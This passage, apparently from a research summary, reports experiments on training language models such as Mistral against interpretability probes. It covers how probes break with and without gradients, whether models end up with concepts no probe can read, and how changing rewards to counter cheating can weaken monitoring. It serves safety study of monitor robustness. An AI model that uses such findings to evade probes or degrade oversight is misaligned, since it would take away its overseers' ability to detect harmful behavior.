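- He asked how much harder a probe is to break without gradients through it. In Countdown, the original probe kept most of its accuracy without such gradients but came close to guessing with them.
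- He worried that regular retraining of the probe would leave models whose concepts no probe could easily read. This happened for linear probes in the small network but not in the language models.

One commenter on Nanda's post expected reinforcement learning without gradients through the probe to be worse, because its effects would spread to more probes. The results so far suggest the opposite. But many of these experiments were run only once, and Fel and colleagues say it is still unknown whether the findings hold for the largest models and longest training runs.

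Avoiding internal signals during training can leave more harmful behavior in place. Fel and colleagues also trained Mistral on pairs of better and worse answers, ranked by a separate judge that reads only text. This kept the original probe's AUROC at 0.86 and left the model answering 92% of safe prompts, but it lowered the harm score only to 0.25. The reward from a frozen copy had brought that score close to 0 with a similar AUROC, although that model answered fewer safe prompts. They also point out that ordinary training can weaken monitoring, for example when developers change the reward each time they notice a new form of cheating.

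*The Most Forbidden Technique is not always forbidden* suggests that training on one monitoring method may be acceptable if others remain, and that the real danger is having no reliable ones left. For a feature guarantee, this would mean keeping the features in the proof, and the probes that check their meaning, out of the training signal. But that separation can't be complete, because features overlap and training on one can shift the readings of others.
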